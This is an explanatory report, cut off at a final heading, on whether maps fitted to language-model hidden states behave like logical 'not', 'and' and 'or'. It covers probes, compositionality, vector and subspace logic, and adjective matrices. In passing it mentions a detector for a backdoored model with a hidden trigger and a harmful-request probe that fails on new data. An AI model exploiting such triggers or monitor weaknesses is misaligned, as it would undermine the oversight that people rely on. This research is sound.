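# Do operations learned on a model's internal representations generalize the way logical operators do?

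## Hidden states, fitted maps and what a logical operator must do

A neural network that processes language turns each statement into lists of numbers and computes its answers from them. Some researchers ask whether the numbers for a compound statement, such as "the door is not open", are related in a regular way to the numbers for its parts. To test this, they can collect the numbers for many statements and their negations, then estimate a simple mathematical rule that turns the first into the second. If the rule also works on statements that were not used to estimate it, the network may contain something like a "not", but this result alone does not prove it.

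Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, estimated such a rule for a small network that had learned to describe objects to a listener without any language data. The rule behaved like "not" on 97% of individual decisions about objects, but it reproduced the whole meaning of the negated message only 45% of the time. The network may have a general negation operation that the rule captures roughly, or the rule may have been flexible and the test on individual decisions lenient. These explanations predict different results on untested cases, and telling them apart requires some definitions.

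### Hidden states and least-squares fitting

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to each vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the update for layer ℓ as

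h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

A *hidden state* is the vector a network holds at a given layer and position while it processes an input. The attention term (Attn) brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP term transforms each position separately, starting from h′_ℓ, the sum of the first two terms.

Attention moves information along the text, so the state at the last token of a sentence can encode something about the whole sentence, and analysts often use that state to represent the sentence. Others average the states at several positions, so two studies of the same model may disagree only because they took their vectors from different places. Andreas and Klein did not have to make this choice, because their network, an older recurrent type, compressed its whole input into one state of 64 numbers.

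A map is a rule that takes one vector to another. A *linear map* computes each number in the output as a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, and the table of weights is a matrix. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (−x, y) is linear and mirrors the plane across its vertical axis. Linear maps can stretch, rotate, mirror or flatten a space, but they cannot bend it or apply different rules in different regions. Analysts favour these restricted maps because a very flexible map could perform the logical operation itself, and its success would reveal little about the network.

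Analysts usually find the weights by *least squares*. Given pairs of states f and f′, where f′ behaves as the negation of f, Andreas and Klein chose the matrix N that minimizes the sum of ‖Nf − f′‖², the total squared distance between the map's outputs and their targets. Suppose each state held a single number, and the examples paired 1 with −1.1 and 2 with −1.9. No single multiplier fits both pairs exactly. Least squares gives −0.98, which misses the first target by 0.12 and the second by 0.06. With 64 numbers per state, the procedure is the same, but N has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

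### Reading a label and producing a state

Two kinds of fitted object appear throughout this literature. They are easy to confuse because both start from hidden states and may be linear.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it as a function from a state to some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. A probe might also predict whether a statement is true or whether it is negated. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. A *fitted operator* is a map, estimated from examples, that takes one or two hidden states to another hidden state and is meant to act as "not", "and" or "or". Unlike a probe's label, its output is a full vector that the rest of the network could in principle process further.

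*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B's states for a phrase "Y" with its states for "not Y" and finds that one direction approximately separates the two groups at layer 11. A probe can therefore detect that a negation is present, but a fitted "not" must also preserve the content being negated. It has to turn the state for "the door is open" into a state for "the door is not open", and not into one for "the soup is not hot". If a map sent every input to the same point on the negated side, the probe would classify every output as negated, even though all of the content had been lost.

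Besides accuracy, many studies of probes report the *AUROC*, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A value of 0 means the classifier separates the two groups perfectly but with the sign reversed, which is relevant to negation.

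High scores can also mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector that reached an AUROC above 0.99 at spotting when a model with a hidden trigger was about to misbehave. Its designers attributed this to the distance between the two groups of states, which was so large that many different directions would have separated them. In such a case, the score shows that the groups differ but is little evidence for the particular direction the analyst fitted.

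### The matching condition

What would a fitted "not" have to achieve? Semantics, the study of meaning, has a standard answer. On the principle of compositionality, structure and the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of a complex expression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the formal version that the logician Richard Montague proposed in 1970:

m(F(e₁, …, e_k)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(e_k))

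Here F is a rule that builds an expression out of smaller ones, m assigns meanings, and G is an operation on meanings. The meaning of the built expression must equal the result of applying G to the meanings of its parts. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) applies the requirement to networks, replacing Montague's meanings with learned representations.

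For negation, write h(A) for the hidden state for statement A, N for the fitted operator, and T for the meaning that a state carries. The *matching condition* is then

T(N h(A)) = T(h(not A))

Applying the fitted operator to the state for A must give a state that means the same as the state for "not A". For "and", a map M with two inputs must satisfy T(M(h(A), h(B))) = T(h(A and B)).

The condition depends on what counts as having the same meaning. Here, states have the same meaning if they share *truth conditions*, the situations in which a statement is true. Requiring identical vectors would be too strict, since a state may also encode wording or sentence length, which don't affect what the statement claims. Requiring only that the vectors be close may be too lenient, because the network can be sensitive to a small numerical difference. Andreas and Klein could apply the truth-conditions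 standard directly. They held a state fixed, ran the listener half of their network on it in many alternative scenes, and recorded in a table whether it picked out each object. One scene would not have been enough. If the only blue object in a scene is also the only triangle, "the blue one" and "the triangle" pick out the same object, and only other scenes can show that they differ in meaning.

A full table is a severe test because one wrong entry means failure. If errors were independent, a map that was right 97% of the time would get all 26 entries in a table right about 45% of the time (0.97²⁶ ≈ 0.45). Real errors tend to cluster, so this calculation is only a guide, but it shows how two such different figures can describe the same map.

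Ordinary language models have no listener that returns tables, so researchers often measure distance instead. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) fits functions that predict a phrase's state from the states of its two parts and scores them by cosine distance, which measures the angle between the predicted and actual vectors. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) uses mean squared error, with separate operators for modifiers such as "twice" and connectors such as "then". In the version it uses during training, however, the target state for a phrase is the average of the states of its two parts, and the operator receives both parts as input. A map that averages its inputs therefore matches the target exactly, whatever the network has learned. The matching condition tests the network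 only if the compound's state comes from somewhere other than the formula under test.

A good fit is also uninformative if the map may take any form. Andreas proves that when every input has its own unique derivation from parts, some composition function always fits perfectly. That function can be a lookup table that takes the representations of two parts and returns whatever representation the network produced for the whole. A good fit becomes informative when the analyst chooses a restricted kind of map in advance, such as a linear one, and tests the map on cases that were not used to choose it.

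The right-hand side of the matching condition is the network's own state for "not A", which may not represent the negation correctly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models ordinary questions and their negated versions. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated version in 37–71% of cases, for instance "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. An operator that matched such a model's states perfectly could reproduce these mistakes. It is therefore safer to check the operator's output against logic too, as Andreas and Klein did when they compared their map's output with the truth conditions of the negated expression.

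### Operator laws and unrestricted operands

In classical logic, "not", "and" and "or" are truth-functional, meaning that the truth value of the result depends only on the truth values of the statements they apply to. "Not A" is true exactly when A is false, "A and B" is true when both are true, and "A or B" is true when at least one is. (In English, "or" sometimes excludes the case where both hold.) Certain equations follow from these definitions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* lists them among its rules of replacement, which allow one expression to replace another. In the table, N, M_and and M_or are fitted operators, h and k are states, and ≡ means "has the same truth conditions as".

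| Law | For statements | For fitted operators |
|---|---|---|
| Double negation | not not A ≡ A | N(N h) ≡ h |
| Commutativity | A and B ≡ B and A | M_and(h, k) ≡ M_and(k, h) |
| Idempotence | A and A ≡ A | M_and(h, h) ≡ h |
| De Morgan | not (A and B) ≡ (not A) or (not B) | N(M_and(h, k)) ≡ M_or(N h, N k) |

Commutativity and idempotence also hold for "or", and De Morgan's law still holds when "and" and "or" are swapped. These *operator laws* are useful tests because an analyst can check them without collecting new compound sentences. De Morgan's law is especially demanding because it relates three operators that researchers normally fit one at a time.

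However, the laws cannot replace the matching condition. The map that leaves every state unchanged satisfies double negation but does not negate anything. A map may also satisfy a law only because of how it is built. Andreas and Klein gave their "and" and "or" the form Mf + Mf′, with the same matrix for both inputs, so swapping the inputs could never change the output. This was a sensible design choice, but it means that commutativity is not evidence about their network.

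Logical operators also place no restriction on their *operands*, the statements they apply to. The grammar of propositional logic is recursive: any statement letter is a formula; if α is a formula, so is "not α"; and if α and β are formulas, so are "α and β" and "α or β". An operator can therefore apply to a formula that already contains operators, as in "not (Q or not R)". Its meaning stays the same because its truth table determines the result from the operands' truth values alone, whatever the operands are about and however they were built.

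A fitted operator N is not guaranteed to work on its own output. The analyst estimated N from states that the network produced while processing real statements, but N h(A) may not closely resemble any state the network would produce by itself. It could carry the right truth conditions and still differ from h(not A) in other ways, and those differences might affect the result of applying N again. So an operator could satisfy the matching condition for every simple statement and still break the law of double negation.

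### A ladder of generalization

"It generalizes" can therefore mean several things, depending on how far the test cases lie from the examples used for fitting. Five distances matter here:

1. *New examples.* The test uses fresh statements from the same source. An operator fitted on some statements about cities has to negate other statements about cities.
2. *New topics.* The operator fitted on cities has to negate statements about animals or arithmetic.
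3. *New operand types.* The fitting examples were short affirmative sentences, and the test applies the operator to statements of another form, such as comparisons, disjunctions or sentences that already contain a "not".
4. *New combinations of operators.* The fitting examples included "not A" and "A and B", but never the two together, and the test asks for "(not A) and B".
5. *Nested use.* The output of one fitted operator becomes the input of the next, as in N(M_and(N h, k)), possibly to a depth that no fitting example reached.

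The order roughly follows difficulty, but not strictly, since an operator might handle double negation on cities and still fail on animals. The harder levels correspond to two familiar ideas in the study of language, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls systematicity and productivity. Systematicity means that people who understand some complex expressions can usually understand others that recombine the same parts. Productivity means that they can understand a very large, perhaps infinite, number of expressions they have never met. Andreas and Klein tested negation on new examples. They described the repeated, hierarchical application of their operators as a major question that their analysis left open.

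Different kinds of failure show up at different heights. *Overfitting* means that a map captures accidents of its fitting examples which do not recur elsewhere. The danger grows with the number of adjustable weights. Given 64 or fewer linearly independent states of 64 numbers each, some matrix sends them exactly onto any targets whatever, including random ones. New examples expose the problem quickly, and more fitting data usually reduces it. (Control tasks, which keep the inputs but randomize the labels, measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing alone.)

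A map can also capture a real, reliably recurring feature of the states that is not the target. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe that actually detects word frequency, because the two correlate. For Google's small model Gemma-3-4b-it, *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that one probe for harmful requests was right 99.6% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 29.5% of the time on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The paper suggests that probes like this one may have learned surface patterns of wording instead of harmfulness.

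More data from the same source does not help with this second problem, because it contains the same misleading feature. Suppose every negated sentence in the fitting set contains the word "not". A map could then learn to add the trace that word leaves in the hidden state, and it might do well on new examples and even new topics. But if it were applied to a statement that is already negated, it would add a second trace of "not" instead of recovering the statement without the negation, as logic requires.

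## Which logical operators a linear map can express

A fitted "not" may add a second negation instead of removing the first. Better examples may fix this, but sometimes no examples would help because no map of the chosen form can obey the laws of logic. An analyst can use linear algebra to identify such forms before examining any network. Arguments marked "original derivation" below do not come from a cited source.

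### Truth as a single number

The simplest case is a state that carries only a truth value. In *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010) proposed computing a sentence's vector from the vectors of its words, following its grammar. In *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics*, Grefenstette (2013) took two encodings of truth from their work and examined which logical words each can express.

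In the first encoding, true is 1 and false is 0. A linear map on single numbers can only multiply by a fixed weight w, so negation would require w × 1 = 0 and w × 0 = 1. The second equation has no solution. Negation is still impossible in more dimensions if false is the zero vector, because every weighted sum of zeros is zero.

Unlike "not", "and" can be expressed by a *bilinear* map, meaning one that is linear in each input while the other stays fixed. This map is the ordinary product xy, which equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. "Or" is not bilinear in this encoding, because "true or false" should give 1, but a bilinear map gives 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0 (original derivation).

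The same obstacle affects "all" and "there exists". Grefenstette represents a set as a list with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everything else. If there are no Greeks, the list for "Greek" is all zeros. Logicians count "all Greeks are human" as true in that case, but a map that is linear in each input would have to return zero instead of the vector for true. He concedes that his functions for these words may be naive, so another encoding might avoid the problem.

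Negation becomes possible with either a constant term or a different encoding. With a constant term, the map can be 1 − x, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A linear map plus a constant is an *affine* map, and many regression programs fit one by default. Alternatively, *Generalized "Square roots of Not" matrices* (Mizraji, 2021) encodes true as 1 and false as −1, so negation is multiplication by −1. Whether a linear map can express negation therefore depends on where zero lies. If an analyst subtracts the average state before fitting, and the data contain equally many true and false statements, zero falls halfway between the two groups and a linear "not" becomes possible (original derivation).

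### Truth as two numbers

In the second encoding, true is (1, 0) and false is (0, 1). Negation is then the matrix that swaps the two coordinates:

```
N = | 0  1 |
    | 1  0 |
```

For true, the first row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, so the output is (0, 1), or false. For false, the rows give 1 and 0, so the output is true. This works because the two truth vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other.

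Conjunction has to combine two states. The *tensor product*, written ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other:

(a, b) ⊗ (c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd)

Each of the four possible pairs of truth values puts a 1 in a different slot. "And" and "or" are then 2-by-4 matrices that act on this product:

```
C (and) = | 1  0  0  0 |      D (or) = | 1  1  1  0 |
          | 0  1  1  1 |               | 0  0  0  1 |
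```

| A | B | A ⊗ B | C(A ⊗ B) | D(A ⊗ B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0), true | (1, 0), true |
| true | false | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1), false | (1, 0), true |
| false | true | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1), false | (1, 0), true |
| false | false | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1), false | (0, 1), false |

Each column of an operator's matrix holds the output for one row of its truth table, so copying the truth table into the columns gives the matrix for any of the 16 logical operators with two inputs. *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* (Grefenstette, 2013) arranges the same eight numbers as two square blocks, and the first operand selects which block applies to the second. For "and", a true first operand selects the identity matrix, which returns the second operand unchanged, and a false one selects a block that always returns false.

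If one operand never changes, "and" becomes an ordinary linear map of the other. In his thesis, for example, Grefenstette represents "brown" as a fixed matrix that maps the list for "dogs" to the list of brown dogs. So an analyst who always conjoined statements with the same B could find an excellent linear fit and still learn nothing about how the network combines two varying statements (original derivation).

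### Vector logic and what it leaves out

The matrices above belong to a larger system that Mizraji calls vector logic. It grew out of models of associative memory in neuroscience, although the connection between logic and matrices is much older: Charles Peirce anticipated it around 1870 and Irving Copi explored it in 1948. Mizraji (2015), in *Differential and Integral Calculus for Logical Operations*, represents true and false by vectors s and n (from the Spanish *sí* and *no*) with any number of coordinates. In the simplest version, the two vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. Negation is then

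N = n sᵀ + s nᵀ

where the first term measures how much of s the input contains and returns that much of n, and the second term does the reverse.

If s and n are linearly independent but not perpendicular, Mizraji computes the matrix from pairs of inputs and desired outputs using the pseudoinverse, a generalization of matrix inversion that also solves least-squares problems. His construction thus uses the same algebra as a fitted operator, but he chooses the truth vectors, while an analyst has to use the states the network produces.

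Some laws of logic hold for the matrices themselves, whatever the inputs. Mizraji (2020), in *Vector logic allows counterfactual virtualization by The Square Root of NOT*, writes one of De Morgan's laws as

C = N D (N ⊗ N)

Negating both operands, applying "or" and negating the result gives the same matrix as "and". In the two-number encoding, N ⊗ N reverses the order of the four slots, which reverses the order of D's columns, and the outer N then swaps the rows to give C.

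The system has two limits that matter for hidden states. The first concerns content. In a four-dimensional example, Mizraji takes s = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and n = ½(1, −1, −1, 1). His N swaps them correctly, but it sends any vector perpendicular to both to zero, and (1, 0, 0, −1) is one such vector. If a hidden state held its truth value in the plane of s and n and its subject matter elsewhere, N would give the right truth value and erase the subject matter. A different matrix avoids this:

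N′h = h − ((s − n) · h)(s − n)

N′ also swaps s and n, but it leaves every vector perpendicular to both unchanged (original derivation). For a state that is s plus the content vector (1, 0, 0, −1), N returns only n, whereas N′ returns n plus the same content vector. Both matrices satisfy the truth table, so a test that only checks truth values cannot distinguish them.

Uncertain truth is the other limit. Mizraji also allows mixtures αs + (1 − α)n, where α is the weight on true. For these, his matrices give

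- not A: 1 − α
- A and B: αα′
- A or B: α + α′ − αα′

Double negation still works, since 1 − (1 − α) = α. But "A and A" gives α², which equals α only when α is 0 or 1. A weight of 0.9 falls to 0.81, and conjoining each result with itself gives 0.66 and then 0.43. The product gives the probability that two independent statements are both true, but a statement is not independent of itself (original derivation). A network whose states encode confidence could therefore have a sensible bilinear "and" that fails idempotence, the rule that "A and A" equals A.

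None of this is evidence about trained networks. Quigley (2024) proves in *A Vector Logic for Extensional Formal Semantics* that a standard truth-conditional theory of meaning can be mapped into vector spaces while preserving its compositional structure. This shows that suitable vectors exist, but not that training finds them. Grefenstette acknowledges that the vectors in most models built from word statistics do not cleanly represent the elements of a logic.

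### Double negation and repeated use

Suppose a linear N obeys double negation exactly, so that N(Nh) = h for every vector h. In matrix terms, N² = I, where I is the identity matrix. An *eigenvector* of N is a non-zero vector that N only rescales, and the scaling factor λ is its *eigenvalue*. Applying N twice multiplies an eigenvector by λ², so λ² = 1 and every eigenvalue is 1 or −1. Any state then splits into two parts:

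h = ½(h + Nh) + ½(h − Nh)

N leaves the first part unchanged and reverses the sign of the second, so an exact linear "not" is always a kind of reflection that keeps some directions and flips others. The swap matrix, for example, keeps (1, 1) and flips (1, −1).

Fitted maps are rarely exact. Suppose a fitted negation map preserves the first part of the state perfectly but multiplies the second by −0.9 instead of −1 (original derivation). If a component of the second part starts at 1, one application gives −0.9, which has the right sign and an error of 0.1. Ten applications give 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The sign is still correct, since ten negations cancel, but about two thirds of the signal is gone, so the same amount of noise could more easily reverse the sign. Speakers rarely stack ten negations, but long formulas apply operators many times, and small errors can compound in the same way.

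Least squares tends to produce this kind of shrinkage. Suppose the flipped component is 1 or −1, equally often, and the input also varies along that direction for reasons unrelated to the target. If the variance of this extra variation is one ninth of the signal's, the best-fitting multiplier is −1/(1 + 1/9) = −0.9 (original derivation). With more data, the fitted multiplier would converge to −0.9 rather than −1. Analysts who report one-step accuracy could therefore usefully add the eigenvalues of N or the size of N² − I.

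### Why a constant shift cannot be negation

A *constant shift* adds the same vector c to every state h. It cannot express "not" if double negation must restore the original state, even though having only as many adjustable numbers as the state makes it an attractive candidate. Applying the shift twice gives h + 2c, which equals h only if c = 0, in which case the shift does nothing (original derivation).

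The shift can fail on the first application too. Suppose a linear classifier assigns positive scores to the states of true statements and negative scores to those of false ones. Adding c to a state changes its score by the same amount for every statement. No single shift can therefore negate both kinds of statement, since the change must be negative to make a true statement false and positive to make a false one true (original derivation).

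A shift can still look like negation if the network represents the word "not" as a separate marker and combines it with the rest of the statement later. Suppose the marker is 0 for affirmative sentences and 1 for negated ones, and a later, nonlinear step reverses the truth value when the marker is 1. Adding 1 to the marker then correctly negates every affirmative sentence, true or false. Adding 1 again sets the marker to 2, a value the later step may never have received in training. Double negation would restore the original truth value only if that step treated 2 like 0.

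Affine maps can flip a representation as well as shift it, so applying one twice can return the original. Applying h ↦ Nh + c twice gives N²h + Nc + c, which equals h for every h exactly when N² = I and Nc = −c (original derivation). The second condition means that c lies entirely in the subspace that N flips. The map 1 − x from the one-number encoding meets both conditions.

### Additive conjunction

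Idempotence exposes a difficulty with Mf + Mf′, the form that Andreas and Klein gave "and" and "or" (original derivation). If "A and A" has to return the vector for A, then for every f

Mf + Mf = f, so 2M = I and M = ½I

The operator can only average its inputs. "A or A" also equals A, so the same two-line derivation gives the same matrix for "or". Exact idempotence would therefore make "and" and "or" the same operator, even though their results differ whenever one operand is true and the other false.

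Separate matrices for the two inputs, or an added constant, would not rescue the exact version. Write t and u for the vectors that stand for true and false. Every additive map g(f, f′) = M₁f + M₂f′ + c satisfies

g(t, t) + g(u, u) = g(t, u) + g(u, t)

because each side contains the same terms. For "and", the left side should be t + u and the right side u + u, which forces t = u. For "or", t + u = t + t forces the same thing. As long as true and false have different vectors, no additive map reproduces either truth table exactly (original derivation). The missing ingredient is a term that multiplies one operand by the other, which the tensor product supplies.

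There is an escape if the law, like the matching condition, concerns only truth conditions. "A and A" may then be a different vector from A, provided that the network decodes both in the same way. In the following example (original derivation), true is (1, 1), false is (−1, 1), and the decoder reads only the sign of the first number. The second number is always 1, so a matrix can use it as a constant. Take

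```
M_and = | 1  -½ |      M_or = | 1  ½ |
        | 0   ½ |             | 0  ½ |
```

If the operands' first numbers are x and y, additive "and" produces (x + y − 1, 1) and additive "or" produces (x + y + 1, 1).

| Operands | "and" | Decoded | "or" | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | (1, 1) | true | (3, 1) | true |
| true, false | (−1, 1) | false | (1, 1) | true |
| false, false | (−3, 1) | false | (−1, 1) | false |

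Both operators now match the whole truth table and are idempotent after decoding, but they can fail when nested. If A and B are false and C is true, "(A and B) or C" should be true. "A and B" gives −3 in the first coordinate, and combining it with C by "or" gives −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, which decodes as false. The intermediate value correctly decodes as false, but its magnitude is too large, and the result of "or" depends on magnitude.

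A nonlinear step that resets −3 to −1 between applications would fix this fault. Real networks contain nonlinear steps, and Grefenstette credits Socher and colleagues with showing that the nonlinear function in one type of network can be adapted to imitate "and" and "not". A fitted operator that skips these steps may therefore fail at nesting even if the network itself can nest, in which case the failure would be evidence about the operator's form rather than about the network.

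### The cost of flexibility

Bilinear maps can express every two-input truth table, which additive maps cannot, but their size is an obstacle to fitting them. For states with d numbers, the tensor product has d² entries, so a full bilinear operator needs d × d² = d³ weights (these counts are this report's own derivations).

| Fitted operator | Weights | d = 64 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift, h + c | d | 64 | 4,096 |
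| Linear "not", Nh | d² | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Additive "and", Mh + Mk | d² | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Bilinear "and", C(h ⊗ k) | d³ | 262,144 | 68,719,476,736 |

The two sizes are from Andreas and Klein's network and from Llama-3.1-8B. A full bilinear "and" for Llama-3.1-8B would have almost 69 billion weights, more than eight times as many as the model itself. Requiring the operator to be commutative would only cut that number by about half.

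The number of weights also determines how much data a meaningful test needs. A linear "not" can fit any outputs perfectly on up to d linearly independent states (4,096 for Llama), so a perfect fit on those states is uninformative. For a bilinear "and", the corresponding limit is 4,096², or about 16.8 million pairs of statements.

Analysts can fit fewer weights by restricting the operator to a few directions identified in advance. If two directions encode truth, the 2-by-4 matrix C needs only eight weights. This assumes that these directions are the right ones and that the content of the two statements can be combined separately.

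### Concepts as subspaces

Another tradition represents a statement or concept as a *subspace* (a line, plane or higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin) instead of a single vector. Birkhoff and von Neumann proposed a logic of this kind for quantum mechanics in 1936. In their logic, "A and B" is the intersection of the two subspaces. "A or B" is their *span*, the set of all sums of a vector from A and a vector from B. "Not A" is the *orthogonal complement* of A, the set of all vectors perpendicular to everything in A.

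*Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) applied this negation to word vectors. As *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) explains, a search for "rock" but not "music" projects the vector for "rock" onto the subspace perpendicular to "music", which keeps only the part of "rock" unrelated to music. If "rock" were (3, 4) and "music" were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

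For a fixed unwanted word, this projection is a linear map of the query, but the map from a word to its negation is not linear. Doubling the vector for "music" leaves its orthogonal complement unchanged, while a linear map would double its output (original derivation). Lewis (2020) objects to this non-linearity because, in the framework of Coecke and colleagues, the meanings of words like "not" should be linear maps. She also points out that a word and its negation become different kinds of object. In 300 dimensions, a word is a line and its negation is a 299-dimensional subspace.

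Double negation holds in subspace logic, since the complement of a subspace's complement is the original subspace. De Morgan's laws also hold, and *Algebraic hierarchy of logics unifying fuzzy logic and quantum logic* (2007) lists them among its theorems. But subspace logic lacks distributivity, the classical law that "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". The same work gives a counterexample in the plane, where B is the horizontal axis, C is the vertical axis and A is the diagonal between them. B and C span the whole plane, so "A and (B or C)" is the diagonal. But the diagonal meets each axis only at the origin, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" is only the origin, which represents a contradiction.

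Birkhoff and von Neumann did not regard the loss of distributivity as a defect. *Connectives in Quantum and other Cumulative Logics* quotes them as writing that quantum mechanics pointed to distributivity as "the weakest link in the algebra of logic". The loss is harder to accept for everyday statements. *Why the Disjunction in Quantum Logic is Not Classical* explains that a disjunction can hold when neither of its parts does. For example, a vector on the diagonal lies in "B or C" but in neither B nor C. It also lies in neither B nor "not B". These connectives are therefore not truth-functional.

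*Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that subspaces work particularly well for removing several unwanted meanings at once, but that disjunctions of many similar vectors overgeneralize. Disjunction here means taking the span, and even two nearly parallel vectors such as (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) span the whole plane, including (0, 1), which resembles neither (original derivation).

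Operations on subspaces follow classical logic when the subspaces' projectors can be multiplied in any order. A subspace's *projector* is the matrix P that keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, write negation as I − P and note that the product of two projectors is the projector for "and" only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If the order doesn't matter for any pair, all the subspaces can share one set of perpendicular axes, and each subspace is spanned by some of those axes. Each axis then behaves like a situation in which a statement is either true or false, so distributivity holds (original derivation).

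Moreira and colleagues trained a language encoder to output approximate subspaces instead of single vectors. On tests of whether one sentence entails the negation of another, their model reached an AUROC above 0.90, against 0.49–0.69 for ordinary vector models, although its training did not explicitly teach the connectives. To make training possible, they replaced exact projectors with soft ones that multiply each direction by a number between 0 and 1. Negating twice still returns the original, since I − (I − P) = P for any matrix P. But multiplying a soft projector by itself shrinks it, so "A and A" no longer equals A, much as with Mizraji's uncertain truth values (original derivation). The comparison supports building negation into the representation. It does not show whether a "not" fitted afterwards to ordinary vectors would work, because Moreira and colleagues chose their operators in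 advance and trained the model to produce representations that suited those operators.

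## Operators fitted to word and phrase vectors

Long before Moreira and colleagues trained representations to suit their operators, computational linguists fitted operators to existing vectors. These vectors were derived from word counts in large bodies of text and weren't designed with logic in mind. The method worked fairly well for adjectives, but for "not" it was unclear which vector the operator should produce.

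### Meaning from context

*Distributional semantics* represents a word's meaning by the company the word keeps. Kartsaklis, Ramgoolam and Sadrzadeh (2017), in *Linguistic Matrix Theory*, describe the basic recipe. The analyst picks a list of context words c₁, …, cₙ and gives each word w the vector

w = (f(c₁), f(c₂), …, f(cₙ))

where f(cᵢ) is the number of times w occurs near cᵢ in a large collection of text, or *corpus*. "Dog" and "wolf" both occur near "fur" and "howl", so their vectors point in similar directions.

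Raw counts mostly reflect how common the context words are. Analysts therefore often replace them with a measure such as pointwise mutual information:

PMI(c, w) = log [p(c, w) / (p(c) p(w))]

Here p(c, w) is the probability that the two words occur together. PMI is zero when they occur together as often as they would by chance, and log 10 when they occur together ten times as often as that.

Most sentences are too rare to get vectors from counting, so compositional approaches compute the vectors of longer expressions from those of their parts. They represent nouns as vectors, and adjectives and verbs as functions. An adjective is a matrix that turns the vector for "men" into one for "tall men", and a transitive verb is a larger table of weights that takes a subject and an object.

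The idea of treating adjectives as functions comes from Montague's semantics. A red car is both red and a car, but a fake gun is not a gun, so combining the adjective's properties with the noun's does not always work. "Not" can also be treated as a function. Coecke and colleagues wrote it by hand as a matrix that swaps true and false, but an analyst could also try to learn it from text.

### One matrix per adjective

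Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, learned adjectives this way. In a corpus of 2.83 billion words, they counted how often each noun occurred in the same sentence as each of 10,000 common words. They did the same for phrases such as "red cover", treating each as a single item, so the target vector for a phrase came from the corpus, not from the formula under test. They then compressed every vector to 300 numbers, using only single words to choose the compression so that the test phrases could not influence it.

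The test set combined 36 adjectives with 1,420 nouns, which gave 26,440 phrases that occur in real text. For each adjective, Baroni and Zamparelli fitted a matrix B so that

p ≈ Bv

where v is the noun's vector and p is the phrase's. Each matrix had 90,000 weights, but the number of example phrases ranged from only 202 for "mental" to 1,337 for "new". With 202 examples and 300 dimensions, ordinary least squares could probably have fitted "mental" perfectly and learned nothing. They used a variant, partial least squares, that first reduces the inputs to a smaller number of combinations, in this case 50.

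They also held out each phrase in turn. To predict "red cover", they fitted the matrix for "red" to all the other "red" phrases and multiplied it by the vector for "cover". Then they ranked 40,999 words and phrases by their similarity to the prediction and looked up the rank of the observed vector for "red cover", where 1 is best.

| Prediction | Rank reached by the best quarter of phrases | Median rank |
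|---|---|---|
| Adjective matrix times noun | 17 | 170 |
| Adjective vector plus noun vector | 27 | 257 |
| Noun vector alone | 72 | 448 |
| Adjective and noun multiplied number by number | 279 | 1,000 or worse |
| One linear map shared by all adjectives | 629 | 1,000 or worse |

The matrices did best, with a median rank of 170, which is within the top 0.5%. But the unchanged noun vector also reached the top 1.1%, so much of the apparent success comes from the overlap in meaning between a phrase and its noun, such as "red cover" and "cover". This matters for negation, where preserving the topic is easier than capturing the negation itself.

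For 27% of phrases, the observed vector was not among the 1,000 nearest to the prediction. Baroni and Zamparelli suspect that many of these failures are due to poor observed vectors. For example, the observed vector for "historical thing" was closest to "different today", whereas their predicted vector was closest to "historical reality", which seems more sensible. Rare phrases also tended to do worse, as one would expect if their observed vectors were unreliable. This explanation is plausible, but if a predicted vector can be better than the observed one, the distance between them does not reliably measure the prediction's error.

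The test covers only the first level of generalization, since it applies a known adjective to a new noun. The matrices can in principle be multiplied together to produce "sad little red hat", but Baroni and Zamparelli left testing such phrases to future work. The method did best on very frequent adjectives with many uses, such as "new" and "different", which is encouraging for "not" because these adjectives border on grammatical words.

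### Domain, value and "not not bad"

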